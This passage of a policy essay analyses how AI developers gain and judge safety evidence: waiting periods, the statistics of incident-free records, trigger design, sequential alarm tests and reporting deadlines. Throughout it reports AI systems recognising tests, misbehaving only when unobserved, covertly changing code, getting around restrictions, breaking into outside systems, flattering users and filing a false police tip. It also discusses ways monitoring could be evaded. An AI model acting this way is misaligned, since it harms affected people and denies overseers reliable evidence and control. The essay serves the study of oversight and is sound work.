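The estimates come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress will accelerate, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of a wide range. He calculates that the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he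 thinks this slightly underestimates the delay.

The wait can fail to slow AI development in other ways. A company might release many small improvements, none of which counts as advancing the frontier. Staff who use the new model for safety work may learn things that help them build a more capable one. Competitors are not bound by the wait. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may devote to AI research, which would slow work with old models as well as new ones. Amodei is open to such a cap but is more enthusiastic about blocking the training or release of models until their safeguards catch up, because this gives companies a reason to make their technology safer. Lifland replies that decisions about when to block a model would be contested, because people cannot yet assess the risks well enough.

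### Fourteen days or ninety

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. Häggström does not think a company on a course that might destroy the world should be satisfied with less than three months. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop the car, not just ease off the accelerator.

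His estimate favors Anthropic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. In Gould and Bostock's simulation, the same policy gains 37 days, less than half his figure. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If the simulation's trend between waits of 14 and 60 days continued, a company would have to hold back each new model for about six months to gain one year. Even the wait that Amodei wants the law to require is therefore much too short to gain that much time by itself, though he proposes it alongside other measures.

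The case for starting small is partly about competition. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waited 90 days and its rivals did not, it could soon lose its lead, and Karnofsky's argument against pausing alone would then apply. Häggström rejects this reasoning because he thinks a company should take any chance to delay a catastrophe of its own making, whatever others do.

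The other, practical part of the case is more persuasive. Lifland thinks the wait is far too short but still sees value in practising it. Before any company can observe a 90-day rule, somebody has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier, prevent thousands of employees and their agents from using a new model for the wrong research, and show outsiders that none of them did. Anthropic can discover most of these difficulties in 14 days, and a mistake in the procedure does little harm.

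Häggström is right that 14 days offers little protection. The argument from practice is consistent with this, since it justifies the short wait only as preparation for a longer one. Reuters reports that Anthropic may increase the number of days over time, which leaves the company to make that decision when a new model is ready and competitors are close behind. Anthropic would do better to set the time for the decision in advance. After the third wait, for example, it could publish what its staff and the outside evaluators found in each 14-day period and how many of those findings came in the last few days. If faults were still turning up on day 13, the next wait should be longer.

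## What a stage without incidents does and does not show

If people are still finding faults in a new model on day 13, it is easy to argue for a longer wait. A stage in which nobody finds any is harder to interpret, because the model may be sound or the stage may have been too small to expose its faults. People can use statistics to work out how large a stage must be, but only if wider use will resemble the stage.

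### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose the pharmacist rechecks 600 renewals in the hospital's second stage and finds no bad ones. The agent's failure rate could still be well above zero. The chance of 600 good renewals in a row would be 0.999^600, or about 55 percent, if one renewal in 1,000 were bad, but only about 0.2 percent if one in 100 were bad.

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound on p the value that makes this chance 5 percent. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 600 checks without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 3/600, or one in 200. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

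The table shows how many clean checks it takes to rule out lower rates, and how long one clinic would need if the pharmacist rechecked all 34 of its daily renewals.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 working days |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 9 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 35 years |

The hospital can check its limit of one bad renewal in 500 within a reasonable time. Checking its limit on serious injuries would take too long, because it requires 300,000 renewals. Even twenty clinics would need 21 months to make that many, and the developer would probably replace the model before they finished.

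Requiring a perfect record can also reject an agent that is good enough. An agent that makes one bad renewal in 1,000 is twice as good as the hospital requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of passing 1,500 checks without a failure. The hospital could instead allow one failure and check more renewals. The bound then rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 2,400 checks with one failure give about the same bound as 1,500 with none. The hospital should set the number of checks in advance, because if it continues until the record looks good enough, a bad agent has more chances to pass by luck.

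By the same arithmetic, a stage of 16,000 uses has about a 0.8 chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. The staged-release example assumed this detection probability.

### A billion hours of flight

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software, which was supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Testing one copy for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give only even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. More generally, after a period of length s without failure, the chance of a further period of length t without failure is s/(s + t).

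This is discouraging for staged release. If the first stage covers 5 percent of the eventual use and has no incidents, then by the formula, the chance that the other 95 percent will also have none is only one in 20.

People usually have some prior evidence, which can reduce the number of trials they need. Suppose the hospital is worried about a fault that would spoil one renewal in 1,000. If the staff start by thinking the agent is as likely as not to have this fault, they need to check about 4,600 renewals without finding a spoiled one to bring the probability down to 1 percent. If they start at 10 percent, perhaps because they never saw the fault in an earlier version, they need to check about 2,400.

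To be confident after a thousand hours of testing that a program will typically run for a million hours without failing, engineers must have believed something close to that before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that prior evidence, such as a careful development process or a skilled team, could justify that belief. AI developers have even less evidence, because they can't read a model the way aircraft engineers could read a program.

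The most dependable prior evidence is about what a system cannot do. If the pharmacy's software rejects every warfarin prescription from the agent, the hospital can know that the agent will not dispense warfarin by checking one short rule in an ordinary program, without running 300,000 trials.

### When the next users are unlike the first

All these figures assume that the next cases will resemble the last ones. Suppose one patient in 100 at the first clinics writes in a second language, and the agent gets one in 50 of those patients' renewals wrong. About six of the pharmacist's 600 checks would involve such patients, and the agent would have an 89 percent chance of getting all six right. But in a clinic where one patient in five writes in a second language, this fault alone would make the agent get one renewal in 250 wrong, which is twice the hospital's limit. The hospital can guard against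 this by checking a larger share of unusual cases than of ordinary ones. A public release also brings in people who try to make the system misbehave, and a stage limited to approved partners includes hardly any of them.

Some harms appear only at large scale. If the agent slightly prefers one brand of tablet, a single clinic will order a few more boxes, but the brand may run out if every clinic in the country uses the agent. AI agents can also affect one another. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, note that the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and that other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions on doing so. Trials with a single agent could not have revealed this communication, however many were completed without incident.

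Copies of one model tend to share its faults, so their trials are not fully independent. A thousand copies that all handle the same situation correctly may provide little more evidence than one copy does.

### Tests that look like tests

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from behavioural tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning. Researchers found this only by inspecting the model's internal workings. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found models covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. The researchers warn that models may act differently when they recognise a simulation, and say they cannot rule out subtler forms of awareness.

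If the recognised tests were a random 29 percent and provided no evidence, a thousand clean tests would count as 710, and the bound would rise only from 0.30 to 0.42 percent. But the recognised tests are unlikely to be random. Ordinary work seldom offers a chance to do serious damage, so a scenario that does is more likely to look staged, and those are the tests whose results matter most. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it could pass all of them.

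Models also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of one model's reasoning. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack outside a simulation, but then convinced itself that it was in one. A model that has been through thousands of simulations may have learned to expect another.

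The hospital can avoid part of this problem by waiting until the agent has finished the renewals, then choosing at random which ones the pharmacist will recheck. The agent then can't tell from a renewal whether it will be rechecked. This works for ordinary errors, but the agent might also behave well because it has nothing to gain by behaving badly when it renews tablets. The hospital can't test for that without giving the agent a chance to gain by behaving badly.

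### Failures that nobody noticed

A record can also look clean because reviewers missed the failures. If they notice only a fraction q of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(qn). A pharmacist who overlooks half of all bad renewals would need 3,000 clean checks instead of 1,500 to rule out a failure rate of one in 500.

Anthropic's security evaluations had no recorded incidents until July 2026. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic had taken about three months to notice the earliest incident it then knew of, and it began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts from runs with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was found in them in August.

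Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further incidents as severe as the four. The search was thorough, but the n in the formula should be the number of times a model could have broken into something. That number is certainly much smaller than 481 million, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so gave Claude no opportunity to do this.

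### The first critical try

People can learn from failures like these because they survived them. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), however, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning a very capable system has to work on the "first critical try", the first time a system is powerful enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. He expected that researchers with unlimited retries would solve the problem.

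He argues that developers have to train and test a system where mistakes are survivable, but it will eventually operate where they are not. Between the two settings, the system simultaneously gains a better understanding of its situation, more options and more skill at deceiving people, so methods that worked on weaker systems may all fail together. A record without incidents from the first setting would then describe what amounts to a different system. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

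The researcher John Wentworth made a broader version of the argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and repeat. Wentworth thought that if this works for AI, things will probably turn out all right, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. A sudden jump in ability is one such case, but iteration can also fail slowly, because people fix only the problems they notice. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works, and the person never thinks to ask whether it also makes a bomb easy to build.

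Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that there will be a first critical try but argued that people can learn useful things before it. For example, researchers can study deception in weak models and find out which methods catch it. Christiano thought the lack of a second chance made the problem much harder for institutions than for science. Builders have to fix a bridge that keeps falling down, but a developer can continue to build more capable AI without having solved alignment.

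Both sides can find support in the incidents of 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, were active across the internet in June and were hacking other companies by July. On Christiano's view, this is the kind of useful warning that weaker systems can give. The damage was limited, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training afterwards to improve safety. But investigators could reconstruct what happened largely because the agents left so much of it in their transcripts. The incidents are therefore good evidence that people can learn from failures that models don't hide, but they provide hardly any evidence about hidden failures.

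The dispute depends largely on the order in which models gain abilities. If models act on bad aims before they can hide them, and long before they can do irreparable harm, people will see the problem in time to work on it. If models learn to hide their aims first, there may be no visible incidents until the critical try.

Researchers can gather evidence about this order now. When a strong model misbehaves in a new way, they can check whether its weaker predecessors did something similar. They can deliberately train models with hidden faults and see whether testers who don't know the faults get worse at finding them as the models become more capable. They can also apply one model's safety methods to the next model unchanged. If weaker models usually show similar faults first and old methods keep working, that supports Christiano's view. One surprise would count heavily against it, particularly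 if it followed a small increase in ability.

These experiments can't include the critical try, so some of the disagreement will remain. People can still make the last step smaller. Thezvi notes that the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases combined, while Model 2, a more recent model that Anthropic uses internally, is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Lessons from Mythos 5 are therefore more likely to hold for Model 2 than lessons from Opus 4.6 were to hold for Mythos Preview.

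### Anthropic's chain of claims

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tries to turn evidence of this kind into an overall judgement. The report's section on misalignment mainly covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July. The company did not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

It considers the danger that a model could deliberately misuse its access within an organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways to this outcome, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, corrupting those models' training data, or copying itself to computers outside the company.

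Anthropic then divides misalignment into known and unknown kinds. It calls unknown misalignment pervasive if it would affect a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, and context-dependent if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that nobody would prevent.

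| Kind of misalignment | How much harm Anthropic expects from it | Whether Anthropic expects to prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm, with less confidence than for Claim 3 (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

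Claims 7 and 8 are that the eight pathways are a sufficient list and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on.

Claim 1 matters so much because a clean test result is weaker evidence of alignment when misaligned models can hide. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes the tests. If the tests would expose nine in ten misaligned models, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to about 1 percent. If misaligned models can hide well enough that the tests would expose only two in ten, a clean result lowers it only to about 8 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim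 1 were false.

The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models did badly when Anthropic tested how well they could reason without writing their reasoning down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and misbehave selectively. Thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, in which a model with covert abilities might conceal them. Anthropic also disclosed that grading had put pressure on the models' written reasoning during some of their training. This weakens the evidence, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders want to see.

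Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for Claim 3. Earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out to be pervasively misaligned. Experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned suggested that this was somewhat unlikely to happen by accident. Anthropic also considers it somewhat unlikely that the particular training the models in question received would have produced such misalignment, and its alignment assessment found no sign of it. The first and last lines of evidence are not fully independent, because both assume that people would have noticed a misaligned model.

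For Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model would usually need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and monitoring would probably catch at least one. If an attack took 20 steps and each had a 10 percent chance of detection, the chance of catching it would be 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). That figure assumes the model doesn't act when it is less likely to be caught, and that staff can tell an attack from the minor misbehaviour they already tolerate. Thezvi doubts the second assumption. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice an attack at all, given how long it overlooked the break-ins during its own evaluations. He is also not convinced that Anthropic could repair the harm if a model copied itself elsewhere. That outcome may be irreversible, so it needs a stronger argument than the others.

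Claim 4 looks like the weakest part of the argument. As thezvi notes, the model could be misaligned only when it is confident that it is not being tested. Such a model would seem aligned in every evaluation but be misaligned throughout its real work, so calling its misalignment narrow would be a poor reason to expect little harm from it.

The list of pathways in Claim 7 has a similar weakness. If a company prepares for eight dangers, its success against them is weak evidence that it could handle a ninth it didn't foresee. Thezvi points out that the summer's incidents at OpenAI mostly involved incidental damage by agents pursuing their tasks, whereas Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm.

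Anthropic states many of the limits itself. The models' covert abilities might be stronger than it thinks, their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it believes, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Each of these would make a clean record less informative. Anthropic's claims together imply that the risk is very low, but it rated the risk low rather than very low to allow for the added uncertainty. In April, it had rated the overall risk for Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The extra margin is sensible, though Anthropic had to choose its size by judgement.

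### The same conclusion for a different reason

METR's October review agreed with Anthropic's rating but not with much of the argument for it. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

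How long a low rating lasts depends on the reason for it. A rating based on good monitoring may still hold, at least in part, for the next model, but one based on a lack of ability expires when a model gains that ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", but will probably later need restrictions on what models can reach inside the company, monitoring, and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. It also warns that future models may be better able to detect and manipulate tests, so evidence about their inclinations may become harder to trust just as the case for safety starts to depend on it.

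The argument from limited ability shows signs of weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from automating AI research, but it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

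Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Outside investigators should therefore produce their own evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Anthropic could make its next clean result easier to judge by planting faults of each kind in test models and publishing how often its testers and monitors found them. Readers could then estimate q, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

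## Which observations should reopen deliberation, and how quickly

Planted faults can measure how well a developer's monitoring works, but people also have to decide in advance which findings will make them meet again. The hospital's group decided to meet after eight weeks whatever happened, and immediately if the pharmacist found a third bad renewal.

Environmental planners have used triggers for longer than AI developers have. In *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2012), Martin Nie and Courtney Schultz examined plans in which US federal agencies committed in advance to a particular action if monitoring produced a particular result. They were concerned about accountability, because an agency that promises only to monitor and adapt can monitor for years without adapting, and nobody can say it broke its promise.

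In the cycle, a trigger often needs to require only a meeting, because the parties don't yet know what they will want to do. Nobody at the hospital's first meeting could have written, "If the agent misreads appointments, take five drugs off the list." But the parties can meet and decide to do nothing, so for a serious fault the trigger should also require a temporary action, such as suspending the agent until they have met.

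Policy analysts call the quantities that planners watch "signposts". In *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave pair each signpost with a value at which somebody must act. Planners usually make a small correction, but they reassess the whole policy if the assumptions behind it have failed. Britain's plan for flood defences on the Thames estuary follows this approach. After a ten-year review, the Environment Agency moved the date for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Flood planners get decades of warning about rising seas, and AI developers are unlikely to get that much.

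### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Example at the hospital | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The end of the eight weeks | Anything urgent that happens between dates |
| A capability result | The agent passes a test of reading laboratory results | Abilities that the test fails to bring out, and risks that grow while ability stays the same |
| An incident | A third bad renewal | Harm that nobody notices, and a first incident too severe to recover from |
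| A result no model predicted | Eight bad renewals where the worse forecast was three | Faults that everybody expected, and every surprise if nobody wrote down a forecast |

A scheduled review date makes people look even when nothing seems wrong, so it is the best protection against slow changes such as pharmacists losing their skill. If meetings are eight weeks apart and faults begin at random times, the next meeting will be four weeks away, on average, when a fault begins.

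A capability result can reopen deliberation before anyone is hurt, provided that the test can still detect improvement. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score so well that the tests no longer show further gains. If the threshold for reopening deliberation is a score on a saturated test, models have either already reached it or never will.

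Incidents are more persuasive than test results because nobody needs a theory to see that something went wrong. But they come late, so it helps to count near misses too, such as the hospital's three bad renewals, none of which had harmed a patient.

The last kind of trigger is a result that was improbable under every model. One of the hospital's two models of its agent predicted about one bad renewal in five weeks, and the more pessimistic one predicted about three. Even under the pessimistic model, the probability of eight or more was about 1 percent. If that many occurred, the group should look for a cause that neither model includes, instead of just becoming more confident in the pessimistic one. A surprisingly good result is also a trigger. If the agent has been averaging three bad renewals every five weeks, the chance of none in a five-week period is about 5 percent. A report of none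 may mean that the pharmacist has stopped looking.

### A running count of incidents

The hospital's group picked the number three by intuition. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a better method in the 1940s for inspecting military supplies and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald's test accounts for the extra chances to pass that repeated checking gives a bad product, so people can look at the count after every trial.

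Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent counts the sessions, across all its customers, in which the agent exceeds its permissions. The developer tolerates 1 such session per 10,000 and wants an alarm if the rate is 5 per 10,000. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the higher rate.

The test tracks one ratio, the probability of the record so far at the alarming rate divided by its probability at the tolerated rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each incident multiplies it by 5, because an incident is five times as likely at the alarming rate. Each session without an incident multiplies it by about 0.9996, so a thousand of them reduce it by a third. The alarm sounds when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) ÷ 0.05 = 18. The developer gives the all-clear when it falls to 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 0.105.

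Two incidents in quick succession take the ratio to 25, which is above 18. If the sessions between them have already reduced it enough, two are too few. After n sessions with k incidents, the alarm condition is

1.609k − 0.0004n ≥ 2.890,

where 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5 and 2.890 that of 18.

| Incidents so far | Alarm if they occur within | All-clear after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5,600 sessions |
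| 1 | – | 9,600 sessions |
| 2 | 800 sessions | 13,700 sessions |
| 3 | 4,800 sessions | 17,700 sessions |
| 4 | 8,900 sessions | 21,700 sessions |

The test takes about 8,700 sessions on average to reach a result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and about 7,200 if it is 5 in 10,000. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would always need about 13,400 sessions.

A developer that updates its agent has to modify the test, because sessions without incidents lower the ratio and can delay a later alarm. After 5,000 clean sessions the ratio is about 0.14. If an update then introduces a fault, it will take at least four incidents to trigger the alarm instead of two. E. S. Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) led to a simple remedy, which is never to let the ratio fall below 1. Two incidents within 800 sessions of each other then always trigger the alarm. This version gives no all-clear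 and raises a false alarm about once in 100,000 sessions, but it detects the alarming rate after about 6,000 sessions on average.

### False alarms and missed faults

The developer could cut the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to 1 percent by raising the alarm level from 18 to 90. Since 90 is 5 × 18, this means waiting for exactly one more incident, so the alarm would sound after three incidents within 800 sessions or four within 4,800. At the alarming rate, an extra incident takes another 2,000 sessions on average, and it harms someone. To cut the chance of missing a fault from 10 percent to 1 percent, the developer would have to wait for about 11,400 clean sessions before giving the all-clear, twice as many as before.

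An alarm makes a fault more likely but doesn't prove that there is one. If the developer initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent has a fault, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises that to about 49 percent. From a starting point of 1 percent, the same alarm raises it to only 15 percent. A developer that watches for 50 kinds of incident, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who answer a string of false alarms will respond more slowly to the next alarm.

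The right balance depends on how people respond to an alarm. They can tolerate many false alarms if each one only means an hour of reading transcripts, but few if it means switching the agent off in every hospital. The developer could use two thresholds, starting a review at a ratio of 18 and suspending the agent at 90. Some incidents, such as the agent publishing a patient's records, are so serious that the developer shouldn't wait for a second case.

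### Noticing, deciding and stopping

People must notice a fault, decide what to do and then stop the agent. Until they finish, the harm continues, so if use is steady,

harm before correction = harm per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to stop).

Suppose the agent handles 2,000 sessions a day and causes 5 incidents per 10,000, or one a day. The incident count takes three days to trigger an alarm, the committee that can suspend the agent meets a week later, and the computing department needs two more days to act. By then the agent has caused 12 incidents. A better statistical test might prevent one or two of them, while letting the person on duty suspend the agent would prevent about seven. Delay does more harm when use is growing. If the number of sessions doubled every week, the same 12 days would produce about 23 incidents.

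OpenAI was fast on all three counts when it withdrew a flattering model in 2025. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. The new version praised users' ideas and validated their doubts and anger. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

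OpenAI could act within four days because huge numbers of users were complaining in public and it still had the old model. It had missed an earlier warning. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. It later called the decision to release a mistake. A rule that an unexplained objection from a tester reopens the question would have caught the fault at no cost to users.

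The incidents of 2026 took much longer to become known. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June and that the government was not told until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Regardless of when OpenAI noticed the breach, the people responsible for the portal waited about three months before they could check what the agent had reached or repair the weakness it had used.

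In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done no harm, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In both cases the action was over in moments, but the delay still mattered because the same fault could have produced more such actions all summer.

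On 9 October Anthropic published a review of such cases, *Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use* (2026). Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was sensible because what the company didn't know about the fault mattered more than the small harm so far. With access suspended for every evaluation, nobody had to work out first which ones were unsafe, and Anthropic can reverse the suspension. The drawback is that a test without real websites is less realistic, and a model may recognise it more easily as a test.

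### Clocks that start late

Several laws now limit how long a developer may take to report an incident. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must tell the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a limit of 72 hours. Companies that sign the European Code of Practice agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

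These deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they limit how long it can wait to report but not how long it takes to notice. Anthropic took three months to notice the earliest of the break-ins it first found. A legislature could partly address this delay by requiring developers to search their records at fixed intervals and publish the date of each search. The definitions also leave gaps. California's covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a breach like the one in Australia, which apparently hurt nobody.

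Anthropic's current policy calls for risk analyses both at regular intervals and in response to events. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

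By the time a new report appears, the last one may therefore describe the company as it was seven months earlier. Thezvi remarks that even the August report's one-month lag now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year before. The 30-day rule is faster, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes a determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one.

### The AI research threshold in November 2026

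One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI. The company would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it came to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier pace, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. In 2026, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it became an open question whether the second condition had been met.

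| Date in 2026 | Published position on the threshold |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report: research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus: the company may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
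| 5 November | METR: the pace has roughly doubled in a year, and the threshold may already have been crossed in July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model does not meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |

Zinner (2026) identified the changes in the prospectus by comparing its three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models, so the finding can be consistent with the previous day's system card.

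It makes sense to let an expectation reopen deliberation. A model's test scores reflect research that finished months earlier, so a company that waits for them will decide late, and more progress happens during the delay if the pace has doubled. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, the 118 days until its finding brought as much progress as nearly eight months at the old rate. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking it hadn't crossed by then.

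The measurement is very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews with staff, tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With a range that wide, the choice of analysis largely determines whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic could have agreed in advance to meet as soon as the upper end of the range passed 2, and to take the more burdensome steps only when the central estimate did.

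Outsiders also saw a more definite version of the evidence than the company had. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the August report put its central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it poorly conveyed that the company might already be at its threshold. Three months later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Anthropic also did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

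The finding is easier to establish than what changed after 10 November. Anthropic said that it was evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding. The company had already begun some of the work it plans for this stage. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal was to test safeguards internally at least as well as the outsiders who look for flaws in exchange for rewards.

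On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model and would begin the 14-day wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage on the postponement, which says that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security but doesn't mention the threshold. The finding may have influenced the decision, but when a finding is meant to trigger a decision, the record should show more clearly that it did.

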